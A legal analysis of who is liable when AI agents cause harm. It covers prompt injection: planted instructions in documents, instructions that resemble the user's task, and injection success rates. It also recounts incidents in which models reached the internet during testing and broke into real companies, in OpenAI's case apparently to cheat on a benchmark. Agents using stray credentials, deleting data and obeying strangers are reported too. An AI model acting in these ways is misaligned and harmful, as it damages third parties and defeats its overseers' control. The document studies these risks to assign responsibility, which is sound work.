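The user wants the agent to follow some instructions in *u*, since an agent that ignored every instruction in outside text couldn't fill in a form. A manager who asks an agent to open an account with a storage service has authorised it to obey a page that says "enter the code sent to your inbox", because nobody can open the account otherwise. If the agent had visited the page only to compare prices and the same sentence led it to open the manager's e-mail, that sentence would be injected content. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a court has to ask whether the task called for the step.

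Online shopping will produce many borderline cases. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to write their pages to influence agents, and notes that persuasion, advertising and interference may be hard to tell apart. For example, a hotel's claim that its rooms are good value is information, even if biased, but text telling agents to book before comparing prices is an instruction the customer never authorised.

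### Requests from people who are not the user

A person with no right to direct an agent may also talk to it openly. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six OpenClaw agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated machine, an e-mail account, access to a chat server, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Each was set up by an owner, whom it was supposed to serve. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often by approaching them as strangers.

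The agents did most of what strangers asked if it didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 e-mails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number in its owner's e-mail, but disclosed the number when asked for the whole message. In a third case, a researcher sent an agent a secret and asked it to delete the e-mail. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, so after repeated pressure it wiped its own e-mail setup. Its owner had to reinstall it by hand, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. In a fourth case, someone posing as an agent's owner got it to delete the files holding its memory and instructions.

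The same study includes one real injection. A researcher persuaded an agent to keep a set of rules in an outside document that the researcher could edit, and later added instructions to it. The agent followed them, removing people from the chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the document to another agent without being asked. Several other injection attempts failed completely. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often these failures occur.

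The researchers leave open who was at fault for the wiped e-mail setup: the stranger who asked for the deletion, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of OpenClaw, or the company that trained the model. Tort law can narrow the question a little. The stranger asked openly and may not have known what the deletion would involve, so the other parties may be unable to blame the harm on a crime. And an owner who lets anyone write to an agent that can delete things can hardly call a deletion request extraordinary.

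Checking who is asking and limiting what strangers may ask for would have prevented most of the harm in these cases, but neither precaution would have helped in version 2, because the manager wanted the agent to read the document.

### The attacker's crime as an excuse

In version 2, the deployer was careless to let an agent that reads outsiders' documents also delete files far beyond the tenant folders, partly because a document may contain a planted order. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), the deployer therefore cannot escape liability by blaming the attacker, just as the caretaker who left the tenants' keys in the lobby cannot escape it by blaming the burglar.

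The deployer can reasonably reply that the attacker acted deliberately, chose the victim, and exploited a weakness in a model that the deployer had bought and could not repair. Courts generally recognise no duty to protect one stranger from another. If every business that connects a model to its files is liable for whatever criminals make the model do, small software firms will pay for attacks that the leading AI laboratories cannot fully prevent.

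Courts have already faced a version of this argument in cases about stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the Social Security numbers and bank details of a Pittsburgh hospital group's 62,000 employees from its computers and used them to file false tax returns. A lower court upheld the dismissal of the employees' claim, noting that they had not alleged any specific threat of intrusion. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed because the group had stored the data on a system open to the internet without adequate security, and the theft was within the scope of the risk this created. The thieves' crime therefore did not defeat the employees' claim.

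In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets*, decided the same year, hackers stole details of about 2.4 million payment cards from a grocery chain. Banks that had to replace cards and refund customers sued the grocer. A federal appeals court ruled against the banks under the economic loss rule, because their losses were purely financial and the card networks' contracts already dealt with them. The court did not base its ruling on the hackers' crime.

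These decisions only partly help the bookkeepers. The hospital group had required its own employees to hand over the data, whereas the deployer had no dealings with the bookkeepers. But a hacked company only fails to keep someone out, while the deployer put the program that did the deleting into service and gave it permission to delete. The principle that nobody has a duty to protect one stranger from another was never meant to cover people who provide and start the thing that causes the harm.

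The attacker's crime hardly affects the developer's liability either, even though the developer looks more like the fertiliser manufacturer, since it sold a general-purpose model and somebody else decided what to connect it to. If a reasonable developer would have trained the model to resist this kind of line, failing to do so was careless because people plant such lines, so the attacker is no excuse. Otherwise, the developer wasn't careless, and the claim fails before anyone considers intervening causes.

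An injection technique that nobody had foreseen might help excuse the developer, who could not have trained the model against it. It would not help excuse the deployer, because an agent without permission to delete the database cannot delete it, whatever technique the attacker uses.

Under the European product liability directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and this rule covers such attacks too. The directive's recitals give the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity.

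### How often planted instructions work

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Since then, no company that builds agents can plausibly claim surprise when a planted instruction sometimes works. The admission also gives developers a defence, because the law does not require precautions that nobody can take. But it strengthens the case against a deployer that relies on the model alone to resist injection.

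How often injected instructions succeed depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own attacks, hidden in outside content | Average for one | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 27.0% | 8.5% |
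| Message board full of improper instructions | One run | 52% | 0% |

The Gray Swan test used 1,810 attacks, and Astra's safeguards were switched on. In the message-board test, the agent was doing a browsing task when it came across posts encouraging actions such as disclosing private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised that test to provoke failures, so the 52 percent figure is not an estimate of ordinary behaviour. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* likewise cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

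Tests of Anthropic's models vary just as much. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

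A court also can't work out the risk from repeated attempts using the single-attempt rate alone. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 99 percent within 25 attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6 percent after 200 attempts, so the attempts can't have been independent in this way. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others, so the bookkeepers need evidence about an agent that reads documents and deletes files, rather than an average over all agents.

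Newer models resist injected instructions better. According to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test was 2.0 percent, against 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The Gray Swan attacks differed from OpenAI's, so these figures can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes that model as the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark. Anthropic tested it with a safeguard that can pass a suspicious request to an older model.

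Progress like this can change what reasonable care requires of a deployer. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers order 2,000 clear-outs a year, the agent opens 500 documents in each, and one document in 100,000 contains an order to delete somebody else's database. The agent then meets ten planted orders a year. If each order it follows causes a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $37,700 a year with the older model, which follows 3.77 percent of them, and $2,100 with the newer one, which follows 0.21 percent. If the deployer uses the older model, but not the newer one, the risk of injection alone would justify spending $10,000 a year to restrict the agent to the tenant folders.

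The deployer should restrict the agent in either case, because the same restriction guards against hasty orders and the model's own mistakes. At the earlier figure of $50 a run, the expected loss from all causes is $100,000 a year.

### When the planted line resembles the task

An agent may resist instructions that obviously have nothing to do with its task but still follow ones that fit in with it. Gong and colleagues, who published a test of this in October 2026, give the example of a user who wants a workshop announcement written from planning notes. If the agent followed a line in the notes asking for a nonsense word instead, it would abandon the task, but if it followed one changing the starting time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m., it would still write almost exactly the announcement the user wanted.

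Gong and colleagues took legitimate tasks from existing benchmarks and had a language model propose incorrect or harmful outcomes close to the right one, each with an instruction to produce it. In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50 and the planted instruction changes it to 51. Three experts checked a sample of 150 agent-task outcomes meant to be incorrect, and a majority agreed that 98 percent were errors.

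Seven models then faced three attacks at each place where they read planted text, with no defence added to the model. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did not deviate in the same way when it ran without the planted text, which makes this a but-for test.

On two agent benchmarks, injected instructions unrelated to the user's task succeeded at most 6.3 percent of the time. Instructions to do the task incorrectly succeeded 7.5 to 43.4 percent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, and instructions to do it harmfully succeeded 2.8 to 21.1 percent of the time. Despite its perfect browser score, Claude Opus 5 followed instructions to do the task incorrectly 7.5 percent of the time on one benchmark and 16.5 percent on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them about 32 percent of the time on both.

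The comparison has some weaknesses. Gong and colleagues ran several models with their reasoning turned down or off, which may have made them easier to mislead. For most task-like attacks, they also counted a wrong tool call as a success, while an unrelated attack had to change something in the simulated environment. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentDojo, 2.3 versus 32.4 percent.

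The planted line in version 2 is task-like in this way, because the manager had asked for deletions and the line added one more. If the developer defends itself by citing how rarely its model follows unrelated orders, it is therefore citing a measure of a different risk. In a single attempt on AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 13.7 percent of the task-like orders. At that rate, the deployer's expected loss from ten planted orders a year rises from $37,700 to $137,000.

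Injected orders that resemble the user's task also weaken the usual precautions. A user who asked for a payment of 50 will probably approve one of 51 without noticing, and any permission setting that allows the first will also allow the second. Against such small changes, the model's own resistance may be the only protection, which places more of the responsibility on the developer. The database is an easier case because it lay outside the tenant folders, so an ordinary restriction would have protected it.

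### What reasonable care requires

Shapira and colleagues regard injection as a structural feature of current agents and cite Meta's 2025 rule of thumb, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of the following: exposure to untrustworthy text, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. The deployer's program had all three. A jury may treat an industry rule as evidence of what a careful deployer does, even though the rule isn't law.

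Davis Wright Tremaine similarly advises companies to list every agent's tools and credentials, give each agent only the permissions its job needs, keep meaningful human oversight, and settle security, logging and liability in contracts with suppliers. A deployer can also add one of the attribution defences described earlier, or move to a newer model when published tests show a large improvement. Because these precautions are widely known, a deployer that took none of them would have trouble arguing that it was careful.

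Only the developer can make the model more resistant to injected instructions. Reasonable care therefore includes training the model to resist them, testing it with instructions that resemble the agent's task as well as unrelated ones, and giving deployers results for the kind of agent they are building. A low average attack success rate could mislead a deployer whose agent works under quite different conditions. Publishing a high rate does not excuse the developer if a reasonable alternative model would have been safer, but it makes it harder for the deployer to claim it didn't know the risk.

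Users can do much less. Reading every document before the agent does would defeat the purpose of having one. A user should follow clear warnings, avoid giving the agent access it doesn't need, and not leave it unattended when it can both read text from strangers and spend money or delete data. That last precaution is reasonable to expect from someone who runs their own OpenClaw agent, but not from a property manager using a finished product, who usually can't see what permissions the deployer has set.

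A site that hosts planted text is mostly safe from liability in the United States. As Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes, section 230, a federal statute on internet services, shields website owners from liability for content that other people post. It does not cover a site's own text, so a shop that wrote orders to agents into its own pages would not be protected. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a host only until the host learns of illegal content, which it must then act quickly to remove. The EU rule seems closer to reasonable care, since a forum can't recognise every planted line but can easily delete one that somebody has reported.

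Legislation may make some of these duties explicit. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require companies providing consumer agents to avoid foreseeable harm, protect users' data, keep auditable records, and use the care of an ordinarily prudent person. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation, including when prompt injection is the cause. The bill focuses on shopping and similar activities, so it would probably not cover the manager's clear-out.

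Hyperdimensional instead proposes that developers and business customers divide such losses by contract, with terms for compensating outsiders, and that developers be protected from tort claims in return. A contract is a sensible way to decide whether the deployer or the developer bears a loss. But the bookkeepers would have no part in negotiating it, and they would lose their tort claim in exchange for whatever the other two agreed to pay them.

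### The planted line

The manager is not liable in version 2, because the request was limited to old tenant files and accepting documents from outsiders is an ordinary part of managing property. The result might change if the manager had dismissed a warning from the program that it could delete other people's files.

The deployer is liable because it gave an agent that reads documents from strangers the power to delete the bookkeepers' database, when the job required access only to the tenant folders. The bookkeepers can prove factual cause without re-running the model, because an agent confined to those folders could not have deleted the database, whatever the document contained. The attacker's crime is no defence, since the risk of injected instructions is one of the main reasons to confine the agent.

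The developer's liability depends on how often its model follows the actual injected line compared with other models of the time. In the earlier invented example, the developer's model deleted the database in 80 of 100 runs and a reference model did so in 5. If the bookkeepers can show that the reference model was a reasonable alternative at the time, the developer is liable alongside the deployer. If other models of the same period would have followed the line about as often as the developer's model, the claim against the developer fails.

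## The model's own policy: whether autonomous conduct shields its developer

In version 3, the agent used a stray credential to get around a missing permission and delete the bookkeepers' database, though nobody had asked for the deletion or planted an instruction to do it. The developer may argue that the agent acted on its own, since no engineer told it to use stray credentials or could have known that it would.

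### The autonomy defence

Lawyers discussed this defence before language-model agents existed. Matthew Scherer suggested in 2016 that courts might treat a learning system's behaviour as a superseding cause of the harm it does. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, sets out the reasoning, which comes to this:

1. Developers do not write out a learning system's behaviour line by line. They build a system that tries things and repeats what has worked.
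2. The system goes on learning after the sale, so outside influences are an actual cause of what it does.
3. The developer therefore cannot predict how the system will solve the problems it meets.
4. A later force relieves a careless defendant of liability if it was unforeseeable enough.
5. The system's own behaviour can be such a force.

The claim about learning after the sale fits today's agents badly, because the policy π ordinarily stays the same from run to run until the developer replaces the model, and only the text *c*ₜ changes. An agent that keeps a memory can pick up habits from its user, as in Kowert's example of a robot butler that learns racism from its owner and attacks a delivery driver. But then the owner's teaching, which has no counterpart in version 3, is the intervening cause, and the usual rules on later wrongdoers apply.

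It is also doubtful that a model's behaviour can be an intervening force at all. Section 34 of the Restatement refers to "a force of nature or an independent act". In the cases Kowert describes, a parole board released a murderer who shot a police officer, and a farmer broke a road sign that the township then put back badly. In each case, the court excused the first defendant because of what another person or public body did later. A carmaker cannot claim that its own brakes were an intervening cause, however unpredictably they failed, and a model's policy is likewise part of what the developer made.

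Even if a court treated the policy as an independent force, a risk that made the defendant's conduct careless could not also excuse that conduct. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and cannot then blame the tiger. The developer is in the same position if it was careless to release a model that gets around missing permissions. This only removes an excuse, so the bookkeepers still have to prove that the developer was careless, and releasing a somewhat unpredictable model is not careless in itself.

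Kowert notes that unforeseeability can also help a defendant at the earlier stage of breach, because a very improbable harm does not justify an expensive precaution. This version of the defence is much better, but it doesn't depend on the model's autonomy. It is a claim about the probability *P* in the Learned Hand test, which test results or earlier incidents can disprove. Kowert expects courts to reduce developers' share of the loss rather than accept superseding cause as a complete shield. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a white paper from Stanford's legal-informatics centre (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), likewise argues that autonomy should not by itself leave a gap in responsibility.

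### What California's statute bars

California's AB 316 bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It therefore applies to the developer, the deployer and the manager. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code.

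The section does not limit any "other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". Defendants may also offer evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

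| What the developer might plead in version 3 | Effect of AB 316 |
| --- | --- |
| The agent used the credential on its own initiative | Barred |
| Any other model of the time would have used it too | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| Nobody could have known that agents use stray credentials | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability, though hard to believe after PocketOS |
| Somebody else left a live credential in the file | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |

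The statute doesn't make anyone liable, and a plaintiff still has to prove a lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee began its analysis of the bill with the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by such a lack of care.

A developer might drop the word "autonomous" and argue instead that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable and therefore a superseding cause. This case is harder because the argument resembles both the barred defence and permitted evidence on foreseeability. The better reading is that a developer may try to show that this kind of harm was unforeseeable, but may not rely merely on its system's unpredictability. Otherwise, developers could use the foreseeability exception to avoid the bar.

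Federal officials also seem unsympathetic to the autonomy defence. The Federal Trade Commission chairman has refused to treat agents as independent actors, although the commission does not decide tort cases. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts think US law may not cover rogue agents.

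### The break-in at Hugging Face

The autonomy defence can draw on the facts of the intrusions of summer 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could attack software. The test prompted the models to pursue advanced attacks, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its commercial products use. The test machines were not supposed to have direct internet access.

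According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems. They ran commands on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some private data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It did not know whose agents had broken in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face breach the next day. It also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other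 services.

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the solutions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that its training had encouraged such behaviour by rewarding models for answers they obtained improperly, and that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. OpenAI had also trained the research model, which did most of the damage, to be highly persistent.

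These findings seriously weaken any claim that the agents' conduct was independent of their developer, because OpenAI's training had rewarded the tendency that led to the break-in, even though nobody intended it. OpenAI also had warnings. In May, an internal team saw an agent get internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, added restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the internet again.

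Hugging Face could therefore argue ordinary negligence without any new doctrine. OpenAI would reply that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about in another company's software, and that the significance of the agents' communications was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. But it concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also found in preliminary tests that running the models with the instructions and software from its commercial products could cut their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A plaintiff would cite those instructions and software as a precaution OpenAI already had.

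### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where to look. But the machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

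| Model | What it did | Who was harmed | What it did when the target appeared real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | The company, which lost credentials and had several hundred rows of live data exposed | Recognised the system as real in its written reasoning and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran | A security company, which lost credentials | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
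| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | The company running that application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Meta disclosed a similar case a week later. Its model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular replied that this was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed and did not involve a model escaping its test environment.

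Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and saw no evidence that any model was pursuing its own goal. The distinction matters little for the three organisations, because Anthropic trained the models, set the task and chose the testing partner. It was therefore developer, deployer and user at once, although it could try to pass part of the loss to Irregular. The source of the conduct matters much more when a property manager sets the task, a software company grants the permissions and a third company trains the model.

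### When nobody had the intent

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, the law would have been clear, as Stan notes about such breaches in general. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally or knowingly enter a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue for some of their losses. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the Act could apply to a company whose agent broke in without being told to.

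The obstacle to criminal liability is that most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, as Just Security explains. OpenAI says nobody there knew about the break-in while it was happening. An American company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* notes that this requires a human with a guilty mind, and an AI is not an employee. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learned the source. Its chief executive later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

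Tort law has the same gap. If a human assistant had picked up the credential and erased the database, the assistant would be liable for conversion. In version 3 no human meant to touch the database, so the bookkeepers can only claim negligence, which requires a careless person or company. If everyone involved took reasonable care, nobody is liable for an act that might be a crime if a human did it.

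Weil thinks the law needs to change to make AI companies answer for what their systems do (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026). Rossini also sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026). Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties (*Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*).

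A large developer can be nearly certain that its model will destroy some strangers' databases, but under the Restatement's commentary this does not mean that the developer intends the harm. In tort law, people intend a result if they are substantially certain that their conduct will produce it. The commentary limits this rule to cases where the defendant knows that the harm will fall on a particular victim or on someone in a small, localised group, and the developer does not know this.

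The liability gap is narrow on the facts OpenAI has published, because its warnings support an ordinary negligence claim. The gap widens as developers become more careful, since a larger share of the remaining accidents is then nobody's fault. Negligence law generally works this way, and a careful driver who hits a pedestrian doesn't pay damages either. The disagreement is over whether an agent's break-in should count as that kind of accident.

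### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan thinks a model's autonomous conduct should not shield its developer, and proposes that courts change negligence law to reflect this. Under his proposal, a plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model behaved in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated people's legitimate expectations of safety.

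He adapts the idea from product liability. If a new car's steering fails on its first drive and the car burns after the crash, the driver may be unable to show which part was defective. A court can still let the jury infer a defect if such accidents usually result from one and the driver has ruled out other likely causes. The bookkeepers could make a similar case from the interaction log, which would show that the agent was blocked by the missing permission and then used the credential. They could use attribution tests to rule out a planted instruction.

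The jury would not have to find for the bookkeepers. The developer might use its training records and test results to persuade the jury that it had been careful. But the developer would have to produce that evidence, whereas under current law the bookkeepers must find out what it did wrong. Ramakrishnan points out that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Requiring developers to produce evidence would help with this problem, because a developer that had run no tests would gain less from having nothing to disclose.

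The main difficulty is that an agent's misbehaviour is good evidence of its developer's carelessness only if care greatly reduces misbehaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten developers' agents each carry out the same number of clear-outs and one developer is careless. If the careless developer's agent misuses a credential in 1 in 2,000 runs and each of the others does so in 1 in 20,000, the careless developer accounts for about 53 percent of all misuse. If care only halves the rate, the figure is 18 percent, and a jury that inferred carelessness from misuse alone would be wrong more than four times in five. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that some precautions greatly reduce misbehaviour, though it comes from a cyber test, not ordinary office work.

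Courts would also have to decide what counts as analogous to a crime. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that judges and jurors may struggle to decide whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law, because agents can do things that would be very hard for humans. Anthropic's incidents add another difficulty, because whether hacking is a crime depends partly on what the hacker knows. A human contestant who had been told that the whole network was a simulation might not have intended to enter a real company's systems. Opus 4.7 is a clearer case than Mythos 5 because its written reasoning identified the target as real, although such reasoning does not always reliably show what produced a model's actions.

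Ramakrishnan's alternative test, based on legitimate expectations of safety, avoids this problem. Customers can reasonably expect that an agent without permission to delete something will not use someone else's credential to delete it. The bookkeepers could rely on that expectation without proving anything about the agent's beliefs.

### The policy or the assigned goal

The developer might still argue that the agent was only pursuing the goal somebody gave it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents suggest the models were focused on their assigned evaluations. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just …*, argues, however, that faulty instructions don't explain all such behaviour. It mentions an agent linked to Alibaba that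 left its test environment unprompted during training and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency.

In a November 2026 study, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, a series of dilemmas. In each, the model had to either do something harmful to protect its assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. The researchers presented the dilemmas in eight ways, from a choice between two letters to a simulated mailbox that the model had to search with tools.

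For the two-letter version, they compared the scores the model gave to each answer before producing it. The difference, *d*, is positive when the model favours the harmful option, and the probability of choosing harm is

P(harm) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

They then asked the model, in separate questions, which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. From the answers they placed all the goals on one scale and all the harms on another. The scales matched the model's answers for 99 percent of the pairs of goals and 98 percent of the pairs of harms. Finally, they tested whether the two scales could predict the model's choices in dilemmas they had held back:

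*d* ≈ α + β₁*G* + β₂*H*

Here *G* is the importance of the goal, *H* is the severity of the harm, and α, β₁ and β₂ are constants fitted to the model. This sum explained over half of the variation. A more important goal pushed the model towards harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was.

The formula helps separate the parties' contributions. Whoever assigns the task affects *G*, while the developer's training determines the constants, which set how much harm the model will do for a goal of given importance. Suppose that *d* is −4 for an ordinary task, so the model chooses harm 1.8 percent of the time. If a deployer's standing instructions make the task seem vital and raise *d* by 3, the rate rises to 27 percent. Further training that lowered α by 3 would bring it back to 1.8 percent. Both the instructions and the training therefore contribute to the higher rate, and the model's policy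 remains a cause of the harm even when the goal is also a cause.

A court would then ask which of them was careless. A deployer that wrote "finish every deletion whatever it takes" might well have been careless, but a manager who asks for old files to be removed has set an ordinary goal and cannot see the constants.

Jaipersaud and Creager varied the goal but tested only one model, and therefore only one policy. Their results cannot show how much a different developer's training would have changed the choices. Measuring that would again require a reference model. Nearly half of the variation also remains unexplained, and newer models may weigh goals and harms differently.

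Another of their findings could matter in court. The rate of harmful actions that a safety test reports is the product of two probabilities:

P(harmful action) = P(the model makes the choice at all) × P(it chooses harm, if it makes the choice)

In the simulated mailbox and similar settings, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision, rather than from refusals. Suppose the developer in version 3 reports that its model misused a credential in only 5 percent of test runs. If only 10 percent of all test runs reached the point where the model either used the credential or stopped, the model misused it in half of the runs that got that far. The manager's agent reached that point, so 50 percent is the relevant figure.

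### The stray credential

The manager is not liable in version 3. The request covered only old tenant files, and the manager had no warning that the agent might use other people's credentials.

The developer is liable if a reasonable alternative model would have stopped when it lacked permission. AB 316 bars the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy in California, and that defense fails elsewhere because the policy is the developer's own product. After PocketOS, the developer also cannot claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. Suppose its model uses the credential in 30 of 100 re-runs. If a reference model from the same period does so in 3, the bookkeepers can prove factual cause, but if it does so in 20, their claim probably fails. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, the bookkeepers would not have to identify the developer's mistake, but the developer could still defend itself by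 showing that comparable models did the same.

Whoever carelessly left the live credential in the file is liable too. The deployer has a better defence than in version 2, because it had not given the agent permission to delete the database. But the missing permission gave little protection if the deployer let the agent read files unrelated to the job and connect to outside services with any credential it found there. That danger was already known from PocketOS, and restricting the agent to the tenant folders would have been a small burden, so a deployer that did not do so is also liable. If the credential was inside a tenant folder that the agent had to search, the deployer might have taken all reasonable care. If the developer and whoever stored the credential were careful as well, the bookkeepers must bear the $100,000 loss themselves.

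## Comparative fault: dividing the loss into shares

In version 2, the attacker, the deployer and probably the developer are all liable for the same deletion. In version 3, the developer may share liability with the deployer and with whoever stored the credential. A jury divides the fault among the responsible parties by percentage. State law then determines how much the bookkeepers can collect from each party, which may be more than that party's percentage of the loss.

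### What the percentages measure

The American Law Institute wrote a separate Restatement volume, *Apportionment of Liability*, in response to the nearly universal adoption of comparative liability. Under Section 8, jurors weigh the nature of each person's risky conduct and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The nature of the conduct includes whether the person knew about the risk, didn't care about it or intended the harm. The causal connection is weaker if it is roundabout, or if the harm differs somewhat from the kind that made the conduct risky.

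The section gives no formula for combining the two, and the resulting shares don't measure causal contribution. In version 2, the Shapley calculation attributed 0.36 of the 0.80 probability of deletion, or 45 percent, to the manager's request. But the manager did nothing wrong by asking to delete old tenant files, so the manager's share of responsibility is zero. The planted line and the deployer's loose permissions were both necessary for the deletion, yet a jury would probably give the attacker a much larger share than the deployer because the attacker meant to do harm.

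Courts sometimes divide a loss by cause before comparing fault. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* sets out the rule in the Restatement (Second), which divides damages where there are distinct harms or a reasonable basis for determining how much each cause contributed to a single harm. If one company's agent deleted the bookkeepers' database and another company's agent deleted their payroll files, each company would pay for its own agent's deletion. Nobody can divide a single deletion by cause in this way, so the jury has to assign percentages of responsibility.

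### When the victim was careless too

*Dividing Responsibility* (2020) describes a case in which a driver named Beth injures Anne, who may have been careless herself, and the maker of Beth's truck may have installed faulty brakes. The jury may have to assign a share of the fault to each of the three. Unlike the other two shares, Anne's reduces what she can recover.

Suppose the bookkeepers carelessly kept no copy of their database anywhere else, and a jury assigns them 20 percent. Under comparative fault they recover at most $80,000. If their share were 60 percent, the outcome would depend on the state:

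| Rule | Bookkeepers 20 percent at fault | Bookkeepers 60 percent at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure comparative fault | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Modified comparative fault | $80,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence, the older rule | Nothing | Nothing |

Most states use a modified rule. Some bar victims from recovering if their share of the fault reaches 50 percent, and others only if it exceeds 50 percent. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally follow the older rule, under which any carelessness by the victim defeats a negligence claim.

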